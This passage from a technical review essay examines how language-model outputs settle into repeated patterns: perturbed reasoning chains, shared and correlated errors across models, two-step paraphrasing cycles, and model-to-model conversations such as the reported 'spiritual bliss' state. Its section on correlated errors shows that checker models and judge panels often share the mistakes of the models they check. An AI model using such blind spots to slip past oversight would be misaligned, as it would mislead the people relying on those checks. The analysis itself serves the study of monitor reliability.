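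Macar and colleagues also removed sentences and resampled until their content stopped reappearing. Sentences that stated a plan were especially hard to remove. This looks more like a return to an earlier line of reasoning, and the model itself wrote the text that reappears. But a plan may also reappear because the question makes it the obvious next step.

An attractor should draw a model back to wrong answers as well as right ones. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* offers a hint of this. When researchers gave models correct reasoning that already included the answer, the models often rejected it and went on to a wrong answer. To count this as a return, we would need to know that the model was heading for that wrong answer before the researchers inserted the correct reasoning.

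A model's hidden states can contain information about an error, but the model doesn't always correct it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell right chains from wrong ones by their hidden states. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95, and 0.79 after only the first step. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 in wrong chains, against 4.87 in right ones. Attempts to use the information in the hidden states to correct the errors failed.

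### Chaos or near-ties

Inserted errors are large disturbances. In the experiment described earlier, Jaca and colleagues shifted the prompt's vectors by only tiny amounts, and the texts usually separated only after one token differed. Within a single pass, the size of the disturbance halfway through the layers was proportional to that of the original shift.

The sudden separation could come from chaos or from a simple threshold. Under greedy decoding, if the two leading tokens have scores of 5.001 and 5.000, changing the difference between them by 0.002 can swap them. The disturbance doesn't have to grow from token to token, because a near-tie will eventually come along. Exponential curves fit the distances poorly, as one would expect from a threshold, although Jaca and colleagues consider jumps compatible with chaos in a system with discrete states.

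The two explanations predict different delays. If a disturbance of size δ grows as δe^(λt), it reaches a threshold c after

t = ln(c/δ) / λ

tokens. Halving δ then adds a fixed delay of ln 2/λ, which is about 69 tokens if λ is 0.01. If the disturbance doesn't grow, the chance that the next token is a close enough tie is roughly proportional to δ, so halving δ doubles the average wait.

In their main experiments, Jaca and colleagues used shifts of between 0.00025 and 0.0005. Smaller shifts would be lost in rounding error, and larger ones could change the first token. This twofold range is too narrow to distinguish the two patterns with much confidence. Running the model at higher numerical precision would allow smaller shifts and a better test. Looped solvers with transient chaos avoid this difficulty, because small differences in them can grow without first changing a token.

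Rounding errors can make texts diverge without any deliberate disturbance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. The order can vary with how many requests a graphics processor handles at once. Jaca and colleagues cite Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who found that such effects can lead to different outputs. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't guarantee identical text, even with the same prompt and model.

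### Reasoning as switching between regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, describe chains at the level of sentences. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains from eight models. A single linear rule

h → Ah + c

explained about 51% of the variation in the next sentence's state. The rule's errors fell into clusters, so the researchers fitted four linear rules and a hidden variable that switches between them. This raised the figure to 68% on chains they had not used for fitting.

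Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the four regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, exploring, or getting stuck in a failing loop. They also suggest that the clusters reflect several basins that hold the state for a while.

The better predictions support the idea of switching, but a regime need not have a resting state. A linear rule settles only if the spectral radius of its matrix is below 1, as with Parcae's simplified update, so it would be useful to check whether the four fitted rules meet this condition. The rules also cover only 40 directions of the hidden state, which account for about half of its variation. Differences between kinds of sentence, such as plans and equations, might be enough to produce the clusters.

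A broader objection is that describing a language model's trajectories may leave out most of what needs explaining. In physics, a simple rule often generates complicated motion, so studying the motion can reveal something that isn't obvious from the rule. A language model's update rule has billions of parameters, and the text it generates may be no more complicated than the rule. The four regimes can summarise how a chain proceeds, but they don't explain why any of its steps is correct.

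The experiment in which models continued each other's chains supports this objection, because recovery depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on whose text it continued. The chain reveals little if a single pass through the network does nearly all the computation. But if the model works out its answer over thousands of tokens, the order of the steps matters too, and the objection is weaker. In the base-16 problem, resampling the chain showed that the turning point was a decision to convert to decimal. Trajectories may also be simpler to describe as a series of statements than as a series of tokens, since many different wordings express the same step.

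## Separate models that give the same answer

Chains of thought sampled from one model all come from the same weights. But models from different companies also often give the same answer, even though they have different weights and no access to each other's text.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind*, discussed earlier for its tests with reworded prompts, is mainly about this kind of agreement. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. In the main comparison, 25 models answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. An embedding model then converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The score for two answers is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

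Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 79% of the time. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8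 under one sampling method, so a real effect remains within a single model. The lowest average similarities between different models, however, are about the same as the median for answers that express different ideas.

Counting the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 metaphors for time that 43 models wrote for the original study. About 90% compared time to a river. People might well do the same, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Neither study measured how much human answers vary.

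*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports on 20,000 stories from four models made by different organisations, given prompts as simple as "Write a story." Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. Human writers don't seem to favour the name as much, but the comparison is rough because novelists aren't answering the same prompt.

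### The same wrong answers

Two good models will often agree on questions with known answers because both are right, so shared mistakes are more revealing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
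|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that agreement rose with capability in a study of 130 models that compared only models from different developers.

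Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers. Two models that choose independently with these odds will pick the same one 54% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were equally likely. This agreement requires only that the models favor the same wrong options.

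Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims true or false. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, but 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

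Gorbett and colleagues found these two average correlations, the first for models from the same family and the second for models from different families, using a classifier that reads a model's judgement from its hidden states. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%). With another kind of classifier, it was higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%). Choosing a checker from another company therefore gives little protection if that checker is less accurate.

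### Possible causes of the agreement

Separate models could come to give the same answer at any stage of training. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually train it further on people's preferences between answers or on rewards for correct ones.

Separate models may give the same answer because they were trained on some of the same text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models for metaphors about five topics, after an opening that imitated a chatbot ("Sure! Happy to help."). The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often the model used it.

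| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

So some preferences exist before fine-tuning, and different models share some of them. The shared text probably matters, but Fortier and colleagues didn't analyse it in detail. In a preliminary check, they found that how often a comparison appeared in the text wasn't enough to predict how often models would use it.

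Preference training can strengthen such favourites if raters like familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. Among equally good answers, training on such ratings changes a base model's probabilities p to new ones proportional to

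p^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. This works like lowering the temperature.

Suppose two models each give "river" a probability of 50%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 20%. If each model answers once, their answers will match 38% of the time. Training with γ = 3 changes the probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%, which raises agreement to 64%. But if the second model starts with "thief" at 50% and "river" at 30%, the same training lowers agreement from 34% to 27%. Sharpening therefore increases agreement only when the models already have similar favourites, so less variety within each model doesn't always mean more agreement between them.

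Similar preference data could give models favourites that their base models lack. Hamilton and Mimno found that their 11 words were rare in the text used to train the OLMo 3 base model. At least one of the words appeared in 3.9% of the stories used in its later training. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think other companies probably used the same preference data. They didn't retrain a model without these stories, so the link remains unproven.

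Models also become more alike when one learns from another's output. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks. The Qwen model's similarity score with Claude for tool-use habits, such as double-checking a booking before cancelling it, rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Its score with DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59, so the increase was specific to Claude.

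Such training can also reduce variety within a model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 across 15 tasks. Fine-tuning on reasoning from two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Further fine-tuning on data from more sources reduced the loss to 38%, but preference training then removed another 23 points. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original diversity. The effect depends on the data as well as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models have the opposite problem and are too varied.

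### Adding metaphors to the training data

Fortier and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning data more directly. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. These metaphors taught only the format "[topic] is a [comparison]". The model still clearly favoured one comparison for every topic except hope.

The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. If the new metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. If it used the sixth most common comparison, that one appeared in 1% to 12%. A third version of the training data compared each topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich". The model didn't adopt any of these comparisons, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river.

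In a follow-up experiment by Fortier and colleagues, the model learned the food metaphor for time when five to seven of the nearly 1,000 training examples contained it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can reveal or amplify shared preferences but not introduce them is therefore too strong. A small set of lighthouse stories in several companies' data could plausibly have a similar effect, although this experiment covered only one model and five topics.

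### Whether similar training creates similar basins

Separate models have different update rules, so they can't share a basin. They don't share a trajectory either, because neither model's text enters the other's context. It would if the models took turns paraphrasing a text or held a conversation.

Attractor language is still common in this area. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes the loss of diversity as convergence into "over-dominant attractor states". But a model that gives one answer 90% of the time would not necessarily return to that answer after a disturbance, as it would if the answer were an attractor.

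In a better version of the attractor account, similar training gives separate models similar landscapes. Two bowls made in the same mould will each bring a marble to rest at the bottom, even though the marbles never touch. This could be true, but to be useful it has to predict more than the models' similar answer distributions already do. OLMo 3 compares time to a thief in 85% of its answers and Qwen3 does so in 76%. If they answer independently, both will choose "thief" about 65% of the time, so their probabilities explain that much agreement without any basins.

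The landscape account should also predict how models respond to disturbances. Researchers could test this by taking models that give the same answers with the same probabilities and inserting the same misleading text partway through their reasoning. If similar training produces similar basins, similarly trained models should recover from the same disturbances and switch to the same alternative answers more often than differently trained ones. The answer distributions alone don't predict this difference.

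No one seems to have run this test, and the closest evidence is mixed. When von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's disturbed chains, recovery depended almost entirely on which model was continuing. Those models differed greatly in size, so this shows only that language models don't all have similar landscapes. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* provides a clearer counterexample. Its ten small looped networks had the same task and design and all reached perfect accuracy, but they settled in different ways. Networks can therefore have very similar training and give identical answers while their dynamics differ.

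Kim and colleagues cite evidence that different models represent text in similar ways, and suggest that this could explain why models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read judgements from hidden states, and found that errors in these judgements were about as correlated between models (0.28) as errors in written answers (0.25). This suggests that the similarity isn't limited to wording. But the classifiers read a state at one point in a single pass, so they can't show whether the model would return to that state after a disturbance.

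### Agreement as evidence of truth

If two people who haven't spoken to each other give the same account of an event, each account supports the other. The support is weaker if both read about it in the same newspaper, and the same is true of models that learned from similar text.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a claim is true when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a model correctly judges 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. Then 20% of the claims it accepts will be false. Among the claims that a second, equally accurate model also accepts, 6% will be false if the models' errors are independent, and 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

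Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) notes that the rate at which all models fail together limits the accuracy of any method that chooses among their answers. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no vote among them can be right on more than 95%.

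Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' mistakes in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, while the models scored 0.52 to 0.60 against human experts' agreed diagnoses.

Agreement among one model's repeated answers has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT and Claude models in the study also shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so another company's model may repeat the error.

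Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. Catching that kind of error requires a source that doesn't share the models' mistakes, such as a calculation, an experiment or a person who knows the subject.

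## Repeated paraphrasing and two-step cycles

Models that answer separately never act on each other's text. A loop is different, because each output becomes the next input. For example, a model can paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran such loops for 15 rounds and found that each text came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. (This is not the team that built HRM.)

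One of the paper's examples starts with a paragraph praising Australia. The original calls the landscapes "spectacular", a word that does not reappear in the paraphrases. In the first seven rounds, the odd-numbered paraphrases call the landscapes "stunning" and say that people "demonstrate their abilities", while the even-numbered ones use "breathtaking" and "showcase their talents".

The idea of an attractor suits repeated paraphrasing better than most other cases involving written text, because the state is easy to define. At each step the model receives only a fixed instruction and the current text, so the current text is the whole state. Unlike a growing chain of thought, a paraphrasing loop can therefore return to an earlier state.

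### The experiment and its score

Wang and colleagues had eight models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 human-written English sentences. In each round, the model produced ten candidate paraphrases at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the next input. Four of the models also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences.

The researchers compared texts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, relative to their length. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. Their periodicity score is

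τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance. Suppose a loop produces five texts. If the first and third differ by 0.3, the second and fourth by 0.2, and the third and fifth by 0.1, the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama-3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Paraphrasing scored 0.80 on 300 longer, paragraph-length texts. Other tasks on these texts gave similar results, with 0.83 for rewriting in simpler language, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translation and 0.65 for changes of style.

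The last two tasks have a period of two built in. The translation loop alternates between English and Chinese, and the style loop between formal and informal, so texts two rounds apart are always in the same language or style. A score of 0.87 for translation therefore means that a round trip through Chinese changes the text little, which is closer to a fixed point of the round trip than to a cycle that emerged from the model.

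### What a high score can mean

The score compares each text only with the one two rounds earlier, so quite different loops can score well. The table gives four invented examples.

| What the loop does | Distance between neighbouring rounds | Distance two rounds apart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two texts | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops changing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rewrites a different 5% each round | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
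| Produces texts that all differ equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Texts two rounds apart are more alike than neighbouring texts only in the first loop. Wang and colleagues' heat maps of the distances between all pairs of rounds show alternating light and dark bands, so the alternation is real, but its strength is hard to judge without average distances between neighbours. Their only numerical baseline is the difference between a direct paraphrase and its source, which is 0.68 and would correspond to a score of 0.32. That baseline is easy to exceed if later rounds change the text less than the first one does.

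Repeated polishing shows why the comparison with neighbours matters. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round that changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. Such a run would score close to 1 even though its period is one, not two. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had at least one round without changes, but only 56% were unchanged in the last round, so at least 38% stopped changing and then changed again.

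*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrite code to make it more readable. It found that when the instruction emphasised comments, versions two rounds apart were often more alike than consecutive versions. This happened mainly with code from which the researchers had first removed the comments or the meaningful names. Under a general instruction to improve readability, the code mostly settled instead.

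### Why some cycle is inevitable

A sentence with 20 places where either of two words would fit has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. A deterministic rule that turns each version into another must return to an earlier version within about a million rounds and then repeat itself. Greedy decoding with a full context window eventually repeats for the same reason. Since this holds for any deterministic rule on a finite set, only the cycle's short length and early appearance need special explanation.

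A rule that assigned each version a random successor would take much longer to repeat a text. For m versions, the expected wait until the first repeat is about √(πm/2) rounds. *Pseudorandomness and Dynamics of Fermat Quotients* (2010), a number theory paper, uses this result for a similar comparison. With about a million versions, the wait is about 1,280 rounds, and the cycle would on average be about 640 rounds long. The chance of a cycle of only one or two texts would be about 1 in 400. This is a weak baseline, though, because a real paraphrase stays close to its source.

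Exact two-step cycles occur under greedy decoding. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) started several models from the sentence "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B kept changing "begin" to "start" and back. Llama-3.1-8B did not return to the original sentence and instead alternated between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins".

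Wang and colleagues used sampling, but they kept only the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness. If the model's most probable paraphrase has a 30% chance of appearing in any one draw, it will appear at least once in ten independent draws 97% of the time, and the selection step will then pick it. The loop is therefore nearly as predictable as it would be under greedy decoding.

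Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini without that step for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7, keeping whatever it sampled. Between rounds 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer. But each chain had a core of about ten sentences that kept recurring, and the chains spent 62% to 74% of their time in this core, according to a model fitted to them. This looks like a region that the loop often leaves and re-enters, as the earlier argument about sampling would suggest.

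Exact repeats become rarer as texts get longer. In Wang and colleagues' paragraph experiments, perplexity ended at 1.19, so each token had a typical probability of about 84%. A particular 100-token paragraph would then have a probability of 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. A loop can keep alternating between "stunning" and "breathtaking" while the rest of the paragraph slowly changes. In one example, the closing claim that Australia is the best country in the world had weakened by round 7 to a claim that it is one of the most remarkable places on Earth.

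### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues first varied the instruction, asking the model at random in each round to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. The alternation persisted, but these four instructions are so similar that the update rule hardly changed. A longer instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure had more effect, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

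Next they alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the two-step pattern again remained. They conclude that different models gravitate towards the same forms. The models do share a trajectory here, since they paraphrase each other's text, but similar preferences among synonyms would be enough to produce this result. If all four models tend to replace "stunning" with "breathtaking" and vice versa, the cycle will usually continue whichever model takes the next turn.

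Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made successive texts differ more, but the pattern remained. Higher temperatures produced nonsense. If the researchers kept the selection step in these runs, it would have cancelled part of the added randomness.

Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text after every round. Without edits, the score was 0.77. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.73, inserting or deleting words to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. They take the small effect of synonyms as a sign of a strong attractor, but the score would also stay high if the model simply kept each new synonym. The texts would still resemble those from two rounds earlier, even though the loop never returned to its old pair. If the researchers measured distance after editing, the edits themselves could also add up to about 10% to the distance between two texts, because each text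 carries its own 5% of edits. A better test would edit a settled loop once and then check whether the original pair came back.

Changing how the candidate was chosen worked best. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a paraphrase at random in each round, which weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least predictable paraphrase also weakened the cycle, but the text drifted from its original meaning. These results support the suspicion that keeping the most probable candidate strengthened the cycle in the main experiment.

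More varied paraphrases had a small practical benefit. A news topic classifier was 83.1% accurate when trained without paraphrases, 83.8% with the most predictable paraphrases and 84.4% with the least predictable.

### Why the cycle has two steps

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to two properties. Paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that the source of a paraphrase is also a valid paraphrase of it. Models are also self-reinforcing, in that they increasingly favour certain forms as the loop continues.

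Symmetry is the useful property for explaining two-step cycles. It means that if B is a natural rewrite of A, then A is a natural rewrite of B. Strict mathematical invertibility would not be enough. For example, moving every letter one place along the alphabet is invertible, but the text takes 26 steps to return. A strictly invertible rule on a finite set also can't have basins, because two different texts never lead to the same next text.

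Symmetry and a fixed preference together produce two-step cycles. Suppose that in a finite set of texts, the closeness of each pair is the same in both directions, there are no ties, and the model always moves to the closest other text. After moving from A to B, the model either returns to A or moves to some C that is even closer to B. Closeness can't keep rising in a finite set, so the model eventually alternates between two texts that are each other's closest neighbour. In the Australia example, "spectacular" led to "stunning", then "breathtaking", then back to "stunning".

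Real models meet these conditions only roughly, but one measurement fits well. Wang and colleagues calculated how predictable each text was from the previous one, and vice versa. At first, the earlier text was much harder to predict from the later one. Over the rounds, prediction became easier in both directions, until the two were about equally easy. The loop seems to move from human wording, which a model would be unlikely to reproduce, to wordings that the model readily paraphrases into each other.

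A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so repeating the text, which would give a period of one, would fail the task. The next shortest period is two. Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model saw the text before the source and had to write something different from both. The cycle then had three steps. This is some of their best evidence, because the period changed as this explanation predicts when they changed what the model had to avoid.

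### Loops that rewrite programs

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) controlled for the possibility that a high rate of repetition results from having few valid texts to choose from. They had language models make 300 successive changes to small programs and accepted every valid change. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional program that made random changes to the same starting programs didn't converge in a comparable way, so the repetition comes mainly from the language model.

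The length of a cycle also depends on how the model is allowed to edit. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly told models to fix the bugs in a program without showing them its earlier versions. Under greedy decoding, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell into more and longer cycles when it could replace only one passage per round than when it rewrote the whole file. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a broken one, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped.

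### How the instruction shapes the loop

Tacheny's *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two instructions, each run in a loop on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Both loops started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. The other was to summarise it and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

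Tacheny measured similarity of meaning on a scale calibrated to human judgements. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences scored 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negating loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the original was usually below 0.2, and no stable group of sentences formed. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the instruction determines which kind occurs.

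The contrast is large, but it comes from one model and one starting sentence. A single run also can't show contraction, because that requires comparing runs from different starting points. The number of stable groups in the rewriting loop was five, two or one, depending on how tight a cluster had to be to count as a group.

Tacheny reports no oscillation, but the published sentences contain one. From round 3 to round 13, the model wrote that music can "bridge cultural divides" in odd rounds and "transcend cultural boundaries" in even rounds, with small changes of form. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a measure of meaning misses the alternation, but edit distance would detect it. The strict alternation ended in round 14, when the model used neither phrase.

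The rewriting loop also drifted. The sentence grew from 11 words to 27, and by round 50 it described music as connecting people across "time zones" instead of generations. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked such drift in texts passed from one model to the next, and found that toxicity was drawn towards particular levels more strongly than length was.

The negating loop is a useful check on the explanation by symmetry, because negating a sentence twice should restore it and so produce a perfect two-step cycle. Summarising and abstract wording may prevent this cycle, because they discard details that the next round can't recover from the current text alone. Running the same loop with a plain instruction to negate the sentence would test this.

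## Conversations between language models and where they end up

A conversation between two language models is also a loop, but neither model has to preserve what the other wrote. The transcript usually keeps growing, as a chain of thought does, so only broader features can settle, such as the subject, the tone or how readily the models agree. Researchers who describe attractors in conversations usually mean that features like these have settled.

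### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

The best-known case is in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks by its developer, Anthropic. When two instances of the model talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a shrinking vocabulary, as Ko and Geiping summarise in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared in about 13% of tests that gave the model a specific task.

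The 13% figure for conversations that began with a task is more informative than the 90% figure for open-ended ones. Open-ended conversations that all end alike may show only how the model responds to having nothing to do, whereas reaching the same ending from a task suggests a wider basin. Still, a task usually kept the model away from this ending, at least for the length of the test. Neither figure shows whether a conversation would return to spiritual language after someone interrupted it.

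Later Claude models behave somewhat differently. In Ko and Geiping's experiments, which used debates instead of free conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 still drifted towards symbolic phrases such as "Stillness shared". Claude Haiku 4.5 more often commented on the conversation itself. In a debate about New Year's resolutions, it wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern".

Scott Alexander suggests an explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which he calls "just a theory" and bases on a similar effect in images. When users had ChatGPT copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on hundreds of times, the people in it became grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects that each copy adds a bias towards diversity that is too small to notice in a single picture. He suggests that Claude may similarly have a slight bias towards talking about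 consciousness and bliss, because a friendly, compassionate and curious character is "kind of a hippie", and that two copies of Claude would amplify this bias in each other.

Repeating a small bias doesn't necessarily produce an attractor. If each reply moves a conversation 0.02 units towards spiritual language, the conversation has moved 1 unit after 50 replies and 2 after 100, and it never settles. If 5% of the accumulated movement also fades with each reply, the conversation levels off at 0.02/0.05, or 0.4 units, and returns there after a disturbance. Alexander's theory explains the direction of the drift and predicts that models with different biases will drift to different places, but it doesn't explain what would stop the drift or bring a conversation back after a disturbance.

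### Debates between copies of the same model

Ko and Geiping tested this with debates on 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms. Each debate lasted 20 turns, with one speaker arguing for a position and the other against it. In "self-play" both speakers were copies of the same model, and in "mixed play" they were different models. (Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of its cost.)

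An embedding model turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the average vector for the topic. What remained mostly reflected how the models wrote and argued. The self-play debates started close together and moved apart, and each model tended to end in its own region. The pattern persisted when both speakers had a neutral role instead of opposing ones, when the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds, and when they used another embedding model.

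To measure how distinct the regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings / spread of the model's own endings

where the spread is the average squared distance of a model's endings from their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the formula can't give a score below 1. Suppose two models both end at −1 half the time and at 1 half the time. Each model's spread is 1, and the average squared distance between their endings is 2, so the score is 2 even though the regions are identical.

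A model passes a stricter check if its own endings are closer to its centre, on average, than any other model's endings are. Four of the eight models failed (Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5) because Gemini Flash's endings were closer. Seven of the eight passed when the researchers measured distance along only the two directions in which self-play replies varied most. The models' endings therefore overlap considerably overall but differ consistently in a few respects.

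### Settled states or habits of style

An attractor should bring debates on different topics closer together, but this happened for only three of the eight models. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell by about 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. The spread grew for the other five, and more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5. Debates also kept moving away from their opening topic, so 20 turns may be too few to show where they would settle.

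A habitual style could explain much of the rest. A model that tends to praise its partner will do so on any topic, and after several turns it is also continuing a transcript full of praise. Across the debates, agreement scores rose from 0.28 in early turns to 0.69 in late ones, while rebuttals became less common. In a debate on violent video games, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. "Settling" seems a fair description of such loops, since the replies nearly stop changing. It fits Claude and Grok less well, because consecutive replies in their debates shared far fewer words.

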